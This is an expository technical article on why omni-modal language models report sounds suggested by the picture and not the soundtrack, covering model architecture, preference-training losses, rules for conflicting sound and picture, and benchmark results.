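# Training omni-modal models to stay faithful to sound and picture when the two disagree

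## How a model takes in video and sound, and how preferences train it

An omni-modal model is a language model that takes text, images or video, and audio as input together. It answers in text, and some versions also answer in speech. A video clip gives the model two streams, the picture and the sound, and many questions concern only one of them. For example, a faithful answer to "What do you hear?" has to come from the sound, but current models often fail to answer this way.

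*Don't Let the Video Speak* (Baid, Xue and Grauman, 2026) gives the example of a video that shows a police car but has no siren on its sound track. A model that receives both picture and sound reports a siren. This is a cross-modal hallucination, a claim about one stream that only the other stream suggests. *The Curse of Multi-Modalities* (Leng, Xing and colleagues, 2024) shows that it happens in both directions. In one video, a person plans a woodworking project with a hammer in view, and models report hammering although the track contains only speech and birdsong. In another, thunder is audible over a dark village, and models report seeing lightning although none appears. Invented sounds are the more common error and have drawn most of the research, because models tend to rely on the picture when answering questions about the sound (visual dominance).

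These errors are hard to spot from the text alone, since a police car with a siren is ordinary. The source of the error is clear in a test from the 2026 study *Exploring Audio Hallucination in Egocentric Video Understanding*, which ran the model VideoLLaMA2 on a video with no audio input. The model still described a "sound of digging" because digging tools were in view.

In January 2024, Nishimura, Nakada and Kondo published the first analysis, *On the Audio Hallucinations in Large Audio-Video Language Models*. They asked the model Video-LLaMA "What do you hear?" for 1,000 clips and found that about a third of the answers were hallucinated. Many of these were simple misrecognitions, such as reporting a trumpet when the instrument was a tuba. In October 2024, Kim, Oh and colleagues published *AVHBench*, which tests for cross-modal hallucinations with questions about visible things that make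 no sound and audible things that never appear.

### From clip to text

The usual design has a vision encoder, an audio encoder, projection layers and a language model, as Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues describe in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026). The numbers here come from the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), because much of the work on this problem starts from Qwen2.5-Omni.

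The vision encoder cuts each sampled video frame into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. In Qwen2.5-Omni, each patch is 14 pixels wide. A small network then merges the vectors from each two-by-two block of patches into one vector, which covers 28 by 28 pixels.

The audio encoder works similarly. The system first converts the waveform into a spectrogram, which records the energy in each of 128 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. The encoder then produces one vector for roughly every 40 milliseconds of sound, or about 250 vectors for ten seconds. The successor model, described in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), produces one vector per 160 milliseconds, or about 62 for the same ten seconds.

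Encoder outputs are not yet something a language model can use. A projection layer (many papers call it an adapter) maps them into the space in which the language model represents words, so that a patch of police car and a slice of street noise take the same form as the word "car". The system then joins everything into one sequence. In the simplest arrangement that sequence is

$$E = [E_V, E_A, E_t],$$

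with the picture vectors first, then the sound vectors, then the text of the question. Qwen2.5-Omni interleaves instead. It divides the clip into two-second chunks and places the picture vectors of each chunk before its sound vectors, which keeps things that happened together close together.

From here on the system is an ordinary language model. In each layer, every position collects information from earlier positions through attention, a weighted average whose weights the model computes for each input. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats. The attention weights can fall on any earlier position, and nothing in the architecture makes the model use the sound vectors when it generates the words after "I hear", so it has to learn to do this in training.

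That training used more image and video data than audio. The Qwen Team first kept the language model fixed while training the two encoders separately, beginning with their adapters. It then trained all parameters on a further 800 billion tokens of image and video data, 300 billion tokens of audio data and 100 billion tokens of video with its sound. Only about 8 percent of these tokens paired picture and sound from the same recording.

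Selvakumar and colleagues tested how much the sound adds to the finished model's answers. They asked Qwen2.5-Omni to describe the sound in video clips, then gave the picture, the instruction and the answer so far to Qwen2.5-VL, a related model with no audio input. For 85 percent of the words about sounds, Qwen2.5-Omni's word was among the three that Qwen2.5-VL ranked highest. This figure somewhat overstates the role of the picture, because half of the 500 test clips had their original sound, which a model can correctly infer from the picture, and because the few words after a phrase like "the sound of a helicopter" are easy to guess from the text. Still, when Qwen2.5-Omni did detect a child speaking under footage of a helicopter, Qwen2.5-VL would not have chosen the words describing it, which is consistent with those words coming from the sound.

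### Why ordinary clips teach the wrong lesson

In an ordinary recording, the picture and the sound come from the same event, so a clip that shows a cello usually sounds like one. Ma and Lin (2026) point out in *Seeing What Should Be Heard* that a model trained to name the instrument playing can therefore identify it from the image and still earn the full reward. The reward depends only on how the model's answer compares with the correct one, not on which stream the model used.

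Suppose a model is trained on 100 questions about sound, and the picture suggests the right answer to 95 of them. The model can get those 95 right while ignoring the sound. Only the other five questions train it to rely on the sound over the picture. If the model recognises objects more easily than noises, it will learn to answer from the picture first, leaving little error for training to correct. Adding more clips of the same kind does not help, because the picture still suggests the right answer in the same proportion of cases.

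The strength of the overlap in real data depends heavily on which questions people choose to ask. Kim and Seo (2025), in *Do Modern Video-LLMs Need to Listen?*, gave GPT-4o a single frame from the middle of each clip, with no sound, and counted a question as solved if two separate runs both got it right. GPT-4o solved about 76 percent of AVQA, a widely used set of audio-visual questions; 45 percent of MUSIC-AVQA, which concerns musical performances; and 1 percent of AVSpeakerBench, a newer set about who says what and how. Lucky guesses account for some of the 76 percent, and not every AVQA question is about sound. But the spread between the sets matters more than any one figure, because it shows that a dataset can contain plenty of audio and still hardly ever require it.

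Leng and colleagues found some evidence of the same tendency in models' errors. They asked three open models about objects and events that were absent from a clip but often accompany what was in it, such as trees when birds are chirping. The models tended to hallucinate on pairs that occur together more often in training captions. This is a correlation across a modest number of samples, but it is what we would expect if the models had learned which things occur together instead of learning to perceive each one.

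### Preference pairs, reward models and judges

The simplest way to correct a model is supervised fine-tuning, which shows it a good answer and raises the probability of that answer. But this doesn't show the model which wrong answers to avoid. A preference pair does this by giving two alternatives, most often two responses to the same prompt, and marking one as better. In the police car example, the better response to "Do you hear a siren?" is "No" and the worse one is "Yes, a siren is wailing."

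A reward model turns many such pairs into a score. It is a network that reads a prompt *x* and a response *y* and outputs a single number *r*(*x*, *y*). Training pushes the number for the better response *y<sub>w</sub>* above the number for the worse response *y<sub>l</sub>* by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big),$$

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The expression inside the logarithm is the model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer *y<sub>w</sub>*. A large gap in the right direction brings the loss close to zero.

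A judge is any model that scores or compares responses, whether to evaluate a system or to supply a training reward. A reward model is one kind of judge, and a general language model with written scoring instructions is another. Selvakumar and colleagues used the second kind. They had the text model Qwen3-32B read a description together with reference captions of the picture and of the sound, then give a score between 0 and 1 for each stream. Its scores tracked human ratings fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.82 for sound and 0.73 for picture. But this judge never receives the clip, so its scores are only as good as the captions, and most recordings have none. A judge that takes in the clip directly does not need captions, but it is itself an omni-modal model, and may give credit for the siren because it, too, relies on the picture of the car.

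### The DPO loss

The older recipe trains a reward model on preference pairs and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the rewards of the language model's answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. The penalised problem has an exact solution, and solving it backwards for the reward gives

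$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The term *Z*(*x*) is very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts their rewards. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss yields the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO) for one pair:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

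Here *x* is the whole input, which for an omni-modal model means picture, sound and question. The model being trained is π<sub>θ</sub>, and π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability it gives response *y*, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the response's tokens. The reference model π<sub>ref</sub> is a frozen copy from before training, so each fraction measures how much training has raised or lowered a response's probability. The constant β sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the reference.

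Suppose the reference model gives "No" a probability of 0.2 and "Yes" 0.8 for the silent police car, and training changes these to 0.4 and 0.6. The log-ratio is log(0.4/0.2) = 0.693 for "No" and log(0.6/0.8) = −0.288 for "Yes", a difference of 0.981. With β = 0.1, the logistic function of 0.098 is 0.525, and the loss is −log 0.525 = 0.645. Before training, both ratios were 1 and the loss was higher, at log 2 = 0.693. "Yes" is still more probable than "No", because DPO measures movement away from the reference model, and the loss can fall without the better answer becoming the more likely one. With β = 0.5, the same movement would give a loss of 0.478, which is why a larger β lets training settle closer to the reference.

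The division must come before the logarithm. *OMNIDPO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) prints the standard loss with one logarithm divided by another. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so this version rewards the opposite change, and in the example the loss rises from 0.693 to 0.783 as the model improves. The paper's own additional losses, a few lines later, have the correct form, which suggests a typesetting error. *MoD-DPO* (Chaubey, Pang and Soleymani, 2026) prints the same kind of fraction in its reward formula but uses the correct form in the loss it proposes.

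Even with the correct loss, a weakness in the data carries over to the model. Baid and colleagues argue that because the picture in ordinary clips predicts the sound, a model can learn to produce the preferred description of the sound from the picture alone. Training on the preference pair then improves the wording of the model's answer without stopping it from relying on the picture.

### Learning from a group of answers

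DPO trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, while group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, uses new answers that the model writes during training. For each prompt the model samples several answers, and a rule or a judge scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely, again with a penalty for drifting from a reference model. If one of four answers about the police car correctly denies the siren and scores 1 while the others score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. If all four scores are identical, they give no training signal. This also happens with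 an ordinary clip in which the siren does sound, because four answers of "Yes" all score 1 whether they rest on the sound or on the sight of the car.

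## Deciding what a faithful answer is when sound and picture disagree

Training a model to answer from the sound requires conflict clips, in which the picture and sound support different answers to the same question. Ma and Lin give the example of a cello on screen while a trumpet plays. They make such clips, called swapped clips, by joining the picture of one recording to the sound of another. There are four reasonable policies for deciding the right answer to a question about such a clip.

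| Policy | Answer for the cello and trumpet clip | Questions it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from the stream the question is about | "A trumpet" to "What do you hear?" and "a cello" to "What do you see?" | Questions about one stream |
| Report both streams and say that they differ | "The picture shows a cello, but the sound is a trumpet." | "Describe this clip" or "Do the sound and picture match?" |
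| Combine the streams by reliability | Whichever instrument the two streams together make more probable | Questions about an event that both streams recorded |
| Decline | "I can't tell." | Questions that neither stream can settle, such as "Which instrument was the audience listening to?" |

When a clip shows a cello but the sound is a trumpet, the right answer to "What do you hear?" is a trumpet. A model that declines to answer withholds something it could have said, and a model that weighs the cello against the trumpet may get it wrong. For "Describe this clip", an answer that mentions only the trumpet leaves out the mismatch, which is the oddest thing about the clip. The wording of a question does not always settle which policy applies. "Which instrument is playing?" could refer to the soundtrack or to the musician on screen, so "Which instrument do you hear?" is a better test question.

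### The designated-stream rule

Ma and Lin state the policy of answering from one stream as a condition on probabilities. The designated stream is the one the question is about. If *Q* is the question, *A* the answer, *M<sub>d</sub>* the designated stream and *M<sub>o</sub>* the other stream, then a model follows the rule when

$$p(A \mid Q, M_d, M_o) = p(A \mid Q, M_d, M_o')$$

for every possible replacement *M<sub>o</sub>*′. In words, replacing the other stream must leave the probability of every answer unchanged. Suppose the track contains a trumpet and a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.05 for the question "Is there a cello sound?" It should give 0.05 whether the picture shows a cello, a trumpet or an empty street. If the probability rises to 0.4 when the cello appears, the model breaks the rule even though its answer is still "no".

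This rule is only half of what a faithful answer needs, since a model that says "no" to every question satisfies it. A faithful answer needs both invariance, meaning it stays the same when the other stream changes, and sensitivity, meaning it changes when the designated stream changes in a way that matters. How much weight to give invariance is a choice that comes up again in designing the training loss.

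For a question like "Is there a cello in the entire video?", the picture is the designated stream, so the sound must not affect the answer. The correct answer for the same clip is therefore "no" to one question and "yes" to another, and a model that always prefers the sound will get one of them wrong. *When Eyes and Ears Disagree* (2025) tests models on objects that are visible but silent. It describes a trained model that analyses picture and sound separately, then relies on the sound when the type of question requires it.

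The rule is easy to confuse with what some researchers call cross-modal consistency. In *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, Cho and Park (2026) give a model the same content once as audio and once as an image, and count different answers as inconsistent. In a conflict clip, the sound and picture have different content, so a faithful model should give different answers to the question about the sound and the question about the picture.

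### Questions about the recording and questions about the scene

The designated-stream rule applies to questions about the recording, such as "Is a siren audible?" The question "Is the siren on?" is about the event that the camera and microphone captured. Both streams are evidence about that event, so a good answer uses both.

If a video shows a police car and the audio track has traffic and voices but no siren, "no" is probably the right answer to both "Is a siren audible?" and "Is the siren on?", since the microphone would have picked up a siren. If someone has muted the track, the answer to "Is a siren audible?" is still "no", but the silence is no longer evidence about whether the siren is on. Flashing lights and cars pulling over are then the best evidence, and "probably" is a reasonable answer to "Is the siren on?" A model that had learned to ignore the picture would give worse answers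 in this case.

### Combining two sources of evidence

Research on human perception has worked out how to combine two senses when both are informative. Ernst and Banks (2002) had people judge the height of a raised ridge, about 55 millimetres, by sight and touch together. Each sense gives an estimate with some random error, and the variance σ² measures how large that error tends to be. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the most precise combined estimate is a weighted average, with each weight proportional to the inverse of the variance:

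$$\hat{S} = w_V \hat{S}_V + w_H \hat{S}_H, \qquad w_V = \frac{1/\sigma_V^2}{1/\sigma_V^2 + 1/\sigma_H^2}, \qquad w_H = 1 - w_V$$

Here *V* stands for vision and *H* for touch. Suppose vision gives 58 millimetres with a variance of 4, and touch gives 52 millimetres with a variance of 16. The weights are 0.8 for vision and 0.2 for touch, so the combined estimate is 56.8 millimetres. Its variance is 4 × 16 / 20 = 3.2, lower than the variance of either sense alone.

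The people in the experiment behaved much like this. As Ernst and Banks added noise to the visual display, people gave vision less weight and their judgements moved towards touch. On this account, vision dominates when it is the more precise sense, so we need not assume a fixed preference for it. But the seen and felt heights never differed by more than 11 percent, and Ernst and Banks warned that people might discount one sense if the conflict were larger.

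Categories such as "cello" and "trumpet" can't be averaged, because no instrument lies halfway between them. The equivalent is to multiply the odds from sound and picture (or add their logarithms). Suppose the recording is poor and the sound alone favours a trumpet by only 9 to 1, while a sharp picture favours a cello by 20 to 1. If both instruments were equally likely beforehand, the combined odds are 20 to 9 for the cello, a probability of 69 percent. That calculation is correct, but "a cello" is still the wrong answer to "What do you hear?", because the question asks only about the sound.

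There is some evidence that models combine conflicting sources in roughly this way by default. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) gave four models questions to which a text passage and an image supported different answers, and treated neither answer as correct. They blurred the images and scrambled the passages to varying degrees. They predicted each model's preference by adding its log-odds from the text alone and from the image alone, with one fitted weight for each source and an allowance for the model's prior preference. This explained 69 to 86 percent of the variance on combinations of blurring and scrambling outside the fitting data, compared with 45 to 61 percent for a rule that simply follows the more confident source. The study did not involve sound, but if omni-modal models treat sound and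 picture the same way, training them to follow the designated stream means overriding a default that works well for questions about the scene.

### Deciding whether two signals share a cause

All of these calculations assume that both signals come from the same source. *Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference* gives the example of a hunter who sees a branch move and hears a chirp. The movement helps the hunter locate the bird if the bird moved the branch, but is misleading if the wind did.

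Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, worked out what an ideal observer would do about this. In their experiment, 19 people saw a brief visual pattern and heard a brief burst of noise, at the same or different positions between 10° left and 10° right, and reported where each one was. The ideal observer starts with a prior probability *p*<sub>common</sub> that the two have one cause, and updates it using the sensed positions *x<sub>V</sub>* and *x<sub>A</sub>*. With *C* as the number of causes, Bayes' rule gives

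$$p(C{=}1 \mid x_V, x_A) = \frac{p(x_V, x_A \mid C{=}1)\, p_{\mathrm{common}}}{p(x_V, x_A \mid C{=}1)\, p_{\mathrm{common}} + p(x_V, x_A \mid C{=}2)\,(1 - p_{\mathrm{common}})}$$

The observer then estimates the sound's position twice, once assuming the sound and picture have a single cause and once assuming they have two, and averages the estimates, weighting each by the probability that its assumption is correct.

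The best fit to people's responses had a typical error of 2.14° for vision and 9.2° for hearing, a mild expectation that things are near the centre (a spread of 12.3°), and a *p*<sub>common</sub> of 0.28. If hearing places the noise at 0° and vision places the pattern at 5°, those positions are 1.43 times as probable with one cause as with two, which raises the probability of one cause from 28 to 35.7 percent. The best estimate of the noise's position would be 4.6° with one cause and 0° with two, so the observer averages them, weighted by the probability of each case, and gets 1.6°. If the pattern is at 20° instead, the probability of one cause drops to 7.1 percent and the estimate falls to 1.3°.

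The model explained 97 percent of the variance in people's responses, and a version that always combined the two signals fitted far worse. People often gave different positions for the pattern and the noise, so they were not reporting a single blended impression.

The sound and picture in a swapped clip come from different events. An ideal observer who knew this would answer from the sound alone, as the designated-stream rule requires. But a model does not know which clips are swapped, and in nearly all of its training clips the picture and sound came from the same event. In the 20° example, an observer with a *p*<sub>common</sub> of 0.99 would put the noise at 17.5°, close to the pattern. Ordinary clips could plausibly teach a model a similar assumption that sound and picture share a cause, which would help it when the streams agree but mislead it when they disagree.

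### Hard cases for the rule

The faithful answer is fairly easy to decide when a sound comes from off screen. If a dog barks behind the camera while the picture shows a cat, the answer to "Do you hear a dog?" is "yes". The answer to "Is there a dog nearby?" is also "yes", because the camera shows only part of the scene. The clip has not been edited, so a model should not treat the mismatch as a fault. *Perception-Inspired Bayesian Causal Fusion for Audiovisual Source Localization* (2026) applies the observer model from Körding and colleagues to locating sounds that may come from on or off the screen. The method first estimates whether a visible object is the source of the sound. It uses the picture to correct the sound's position only if it is, because adding the picture can only make the estimate worse when the two have no shared cause.

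In a dubbed film, the voice and the lips belong to different people. If the lips form French words and the track is in English, a model should answer "What language do you hear?" with "English". If asked "What language did the actor speak on set?", it should rely more on the lips, which are better evidence of what was said during filming. By convention, viewers treat the dubbed voice as the character's own, so the natural answer to "What does the character say?" is the English words.

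Muffled speech is harder, because lip movements are useful evidence about what someone said but can also mislead. In the McGurk illusion, people who see lips form one syllable while a voice says another can hear a syllable that the voice did not say. *Metacognition in the audiovisual McGurk illusion* had people identify syllables and judge whether the lips and voice had a common cause. When the lips and voice matched, correct judgements about the cause tended to go together with correct identification of the syllable.

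Suppose a muffled word is either "bet" or "get". The sound favours "bet" by 3 to 2, and the lips, which close at the start of the word, favour it by 9 to 1. Together they give odds of 27 to 2, or a 93 percent probability of "bet", compared with 60 percent from the sound alone. A model that treats "What does she say?" as a question about the sound and follows the designated-stream rule has to ignore the lips and stay at 60 percent. The main objection to strict invariance is that it discards useful evidence like this.

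The rule applies only to questions about one stream, such as "Which words can you make out from the sound alone?" Someone who asks "What does she say?" usually wants to know the woman's words, and both sound and picture are evidence of those. The loss comes from labelling "What does she say?" as if it were a question about the sound alone.

I think this reply is mostly right, but it does not remove the cost entirely.

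Even for "Is a cello audible?", using the picture would help a model make fewer mistakes on unedited recordings, because a faint low note is more likely to be a cello if one is in view. The reason not to use it is that people often ask about the sound to check it against the picture. If the model's report already draws on the picture, someone who compares the two counts the same evidence twice and will not learn from the report that, for example, a siren is missing from the sound.

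Ma and Lin label a swapped clip by copying the answer from the recording that supplied the stream the question designates. Some questions designate both streams, such as their example "Is the cello in the video always playing?" The sound and picture of a swapped clip come from different recordings, so there is no single answer to copy, and Ma and Lin leave out the swapped clips for these questions. A person could supply many of the missing labels by hand. For example, the answer to "Do the sound and picture match?" is clearly "no" for a swapped clip.

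### Reporting the mismatch or declining to answer

Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Speaks for Sound*, want the model to report the mismatch. They edit videos of accidents by shifting the sound in time, muting it or replacing it with sound from another video. They then train the model to prefer answers that say the sound is early or late, the track is silent, or the sound does not fit the visible event. For a muted video, the designated-stream rule gives the same answer. For a replaced track, the two policies differ, because "the sound does not match the picture" is true of the cello clip but does not mention the trumpet. Ma and Lin object that such a label depends on whether the streams match, not on which stream the question is about, and in their experiments it worked less well as a training target.

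Reporting a mismatch makes more sense when the task is to find one, as in checking footage for edits. In *AVID* (2026), a model given a short clip has to decide whether picture and sound are inconsistent, name the kind of inconsistency and explain it. For a full video, it also has to give the start and end of each inconsistency.

In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026) present a test in which the right response to some of the items is to abstain. They chose 27 subjects, such as a barking dog, that people can recognise from video, sound or a written description alone. They replaced one, two or all three of these sources with material about something else, and asked factual questions about the subject without naming a source. Human annotators chose the answer supported by more sources than any other, and abstained if there was no such answer. Under this rule,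 a conflict between just a picture and a sound is always a tie, so the right response would be to abstain when the question does not name a source.

When all three sources were replaced, the annotators abstained on about 98 percent of items, Gemini 2.0 on 81 percent, Gemini 2.5 on 60 percent and VideoLLaMA2 on 15 percent. When only two were replaced, the annotators abstained on less than 2 percent, Gemini 2.0 on 44 percent and Gemini 2.5 on 20 percent. Al Nazi and colleagues count the models' extra abstentions as errors, but this is debatable because the three sources then usually show three different things, which looks like a tie. The annotators could probably still answer because the question came with a short list of options that usually left out the replacement subjects. When Al Nazi and colleagues removed the options, the accuracy of two Qwen3-Omni models on these items fell from about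 66 percent to 6 percent. Abstaining on such a clip may well be sensible in an open conversation, where there is no list of options.

A model that readily objects to false details can also do worse on ordinary questions. *Senses Wide Shut* (Nguyen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 500 film clips, with questions that sometimes contained a false detail, such as calling a maroon shirt blue. The conflict here is between the question and the clip, and the models could choose an answer saying that a visual or audio detail was wrong. OmniVinci answered 75 percent of the ordinary visual questions correctly but caught only 7 percent of the false visual details and none of the false audio ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 94 percent of the false visual details and 49 percent of the false audio ones, but it also rejected correct details and answered only about half of the ordinary questions correctly.

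Nguyen and colleagues note that rejecting the question is not the only acceptable response to a false detail in it. If someone asks "What tune is the cello playing?" about the cello and trumpet clip, a model can say the track has no cello and then name the tune the trumpet is playing.

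## How often models follow the wrong stream, and why

Current open omni-modal models describe the sound of ordinary clips fairly well, but they do badly on clips whose soundtrack has been swapped. Much of the correct information about the sound is still present inside the models, which suggests that the main fault is in how the language model uses the sound rather than in the audio encoder. Error rates vary a lot with how a test creates the conflict, so they are hard to interpret without knowing the test's design.

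### Two yes-or-no benchmarks

Papers on training often report results on AVHBench and on CMM, the benchmark from *The Curse of Multi-Modalities*. Chaubey and colleagues, for example, used both to test MoD-DPO.

Kim and colleagues built AVHBench from 1,106 ordinary clips and 1,030 swapped clips. They started from existing captions, added labels for visible objects from an image-tagging model, and had GPT-4 sort the contents into lists of things that are seen and heard, seen but silent, or heard but out of view. Human annotators corrected the lists. The researchers then used fixed templates to turn the lists into questions such as "Is the dog making sound in the audio?", where the answer is "no" if the dog is visible but silent. The benchmark has 2,290 questions about whether something visible is making sound, 1,136 about whether something audible is also visible, and 1,876 about whether sound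 and picture match. These total 5,302, although the paper's introduction gives 5,816. Exactly half of the correct answers are "yes". A separate task asks for a caption of the whole clip.

CMM is smaller. Leng and colleagues collected 1,200 samples in six groups of 200 and wrote two questions for each sample, one about something present and one about something absent. Three groups test whether a model relies too much on the picture, the sound or its knowledge of language. The other three test for associations that models pick up from training captions. CMM has two scores:

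$$\mathrm{PA} = \frac{\text{correct "yes" answers}}{\text{questions whose answer is "yes"}}, \qquad \mathrm{HR} = \frac{\text{correct "no" answers}}{\text{questions whose answer is "no"}}$$

PA stands for perception accuracy and HR for hallucination resistance. Neither means much alone, because a model that says "yes" to everything gets a PA of 100 percent and an HR of 0. GroundingGPT came close to this in the group that tests over-reliance on the picture, with a PA of 99.5 and an HR of 1.0. In the same group, Gemini 1.5 Flash had a PA of 79 and an HR of 36.5, so it reported nearly two-thirds of the absent sounds. When the sound suggested something that was not in the picture, its HR was 86.5. These scores are from 2024 models and are out of date, but the same imbalance appears in newer tests. Each HR within a group is based on only 200 questions, so a score near 50 percent has a margin of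 error of about 7 points.

AVHBench reports accuracy, precision and recall, and the last two are easy to misread. Kim and colleagues describe them as the shares of questions answered correctly with "yes" and with "no", but their figures fit the standard definitions. Precision is the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of true "yes" questions that it catches. For visible but silent objects, PandaGPT has a precision of 57.4, a recall of 86.6 and an accuracy of 61.3, and it says "yes" 75.5 percent of the time. In every 100 questions, 50 have the answer "yes", and PandaGPT gets 43.3 of those right. Dividing 43.3 by the 75.5 "yes" answers gives the reported precision. Its accuracy on "no" questions is only about 36 percent.

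A later paper that follows the description literally will report accuracy on "yes" and "no" questions as "precision" and "recall", and those figures can't be compared with standard ones. One quick check is that, on a test with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions, the two accuracies must average to the overall accuracy. PandaGPT's 57.4 and 86.6 average to 72.0, but its overall accuracy is 61.3, so they are not accuracies on the two kinds of question.

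In 2024, the picture did mislead models on AVHBench. When Kim and colleagues repeated the questions about sound with the picture removed, all six of their models improved, and OneLLM went from 44.3 to 59.6 percent. By 2026, Selvakumar and colleagues found that accuracy was higher with both streams (75.6 percent) than with the sound alone (73.0 percent). They conclude that the benchmark's pictures are not misleading enough to test newer models. That seems right, though an average can also hide that the picture helps on some questions and hurts on others. Separating these effects requires changing one stream at a time, as the Shortcut Index does.

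Leng and colleagues blurred the video of a clip in which a model had falsely reported a sound. As the blur increased, the probability of the false "yes" fell and that of the correct "no" rose. Adding noise to the sound had the same effect on a clip in which the model had falsely reported something in the picture. They ran each experiment on a single example, so the results show that one stream can cause false reports about the other, but not how often this happens.

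### Tests with stronger conflicts

Selvakumar and colleagues wanted clips in which nobody could guess the sound from the picture. They converted sound and video captions into vectors, measured how similar each sound caption was to each video caption, and used a matching algorithm to pair every video with an unlikely soundtrack. They kept the 250 most dissimilar pairs and compared them with 250 ordinary clips. Models were asked to describe the picture and sound, and the scores here are the text judge's average marks, not the share of descriptions that were correct. For sound, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 60 percent on the ordinary clips and 23 percent on the swapped ones. On the swapped clips, MiniCPM-o 2.6 scored 22 percent and VideoLLaMA 2.1 scored 34 percent. Qwen2.5-Omni probably also relied on the picture for some of its 60 percent on ordinary clips.

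*Beyond Text-Dominance* (Yan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when the question names no stream. Each example combined a sentence, a still image and a sound, each from a different category, such as animals, vehicles or musical instruments. Ten models were asked what the example was "mainly about", with one answer option for each source. Over 1,000 examples, eight of the ten models chose the image more than half the time. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 82 percent of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 72 percent. The other two, Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5, chose the sentence in 52 percent. No model chose the sound in more than about a fifth of cases, and most did so in a tenth or fewer. When the sound was paired with only an image or only a sentence, every model favoured the other source over the sound.

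No option was wrong, so these choices aren't errors, and people might also say that an example is mainly about its picture. The result is still useful because it measures the models' default. A model that gives so little weight to sound when it is free to choose has to overcome that default to answer a question about the sound.

*Senses Wide Shut* tests whether models notice false details in questions about film clips. For each clip, Nguyen and colleagues wrote one question about the picture and one about the sound, then made a copy of each with a false detail. One copy, for example, mentions "a loud drumbeat" where the clip has "a delicate string melody". Seven of the eight open models caught at most 16 percent of the false visual details and at most 7 percent of the false audio details. The eighth, Qwen3-Omni, caught 73 and 24 percent, but correctly answered fewer than half of the questions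 without false details.

Part of the low score for sound came from the layout of the test, which always put the correct option last. When Nguyen and colleagues shuffled the options, Video-SALMONN 2 went from catching none of the false audio details to catching 16 percent. The picture was not the main obstacle, since removing it changed the score for false audio details by at most one point in six of the eight models, though it raised Qwen3-Omni's score by 14 points and lowered MiniCPM-o 2.6's by 6. Most of these models were accepting the details given in the question, which is a different fault from visual dominance and may need different training examples.

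Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues (2026) compare models with people in *C3PO*. They had Gemini 3 Pro write about 3,400 items from 25 templates, starting from real video, sound or images and generating the missing pieces. Some items require a model to combine information from several sources, and others contain a deliberate contradiction. Models answer in their own words, so they can't guess from a list of options. People got 88.6 percent right, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.2 percent, Qwen3-Omni 44.0 percent and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni 27.8 percent. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini's lead may be somewhat inflated because a Gemini model wrote the items. Gemini 3.1 Pro is also the newest closed model in any of these tests.

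In one C3PO template, a video clearly shows what caused an event while a recorded voice blames something else. Ten models averaged 5.5 percent, although a model that ignored the sound could have found the right answer in the picture. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the failure partly to models bypassing sound, but that explanation fits this template badly because the models seem to have followed the voice. Spoken claims are close to text, which may be why they can outweigh the picture when a trumpet or a siren cannot. Most of the evidence for visual dominance comes from music and everyday noises, and it may not apply to speech.

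The models did much better when something helped settle the contradiction. The same ten models averaged 61.6 percent on another template, where the voice says that something on screen is only illustrative and a still image breaks the tie. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65 percent across all contradictions between a video and a sound, and 86 percent on the items that added a still image. Qwen3-Omni's score rose from 37 to 78 percent.

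### Questions that never needed the sound

A model can rely on the picture and still do well on many audio-visual benchmarks, as Kim and Seo showed with single frames. In *Boosting Omni-Modal Language Models*, the StepFun-Audio Team (2026) checked nine newer benchmarks with a total of 16,968 questions. They gave Qwen3-VL, a model with no audio input, the picture and the question, and removed every question it answered correctly at least once in 16 tries. They kept two benchmarks whole, one because some of its answer options are themselves sounds and the other because it was already small. Of the 12,037 questions in the other seven, only 3,620 (30 percent) remained. The cleaned collection, called OmniClean, has 8,551 questions, including those from the two whole benchmarks.

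The scores before cleaning show that some of these tests require little use of the audio. On Daily-Omni, a set of questions about everyday videos, Qwen3-VL scored 54.6 percent without sound, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni scored 51.5 percent with it. The comparison is imperfect because Qwen3-VL is a larger and newer model, but a benchmark is a poor measure of listening if a model without audio can outscore one that has it.

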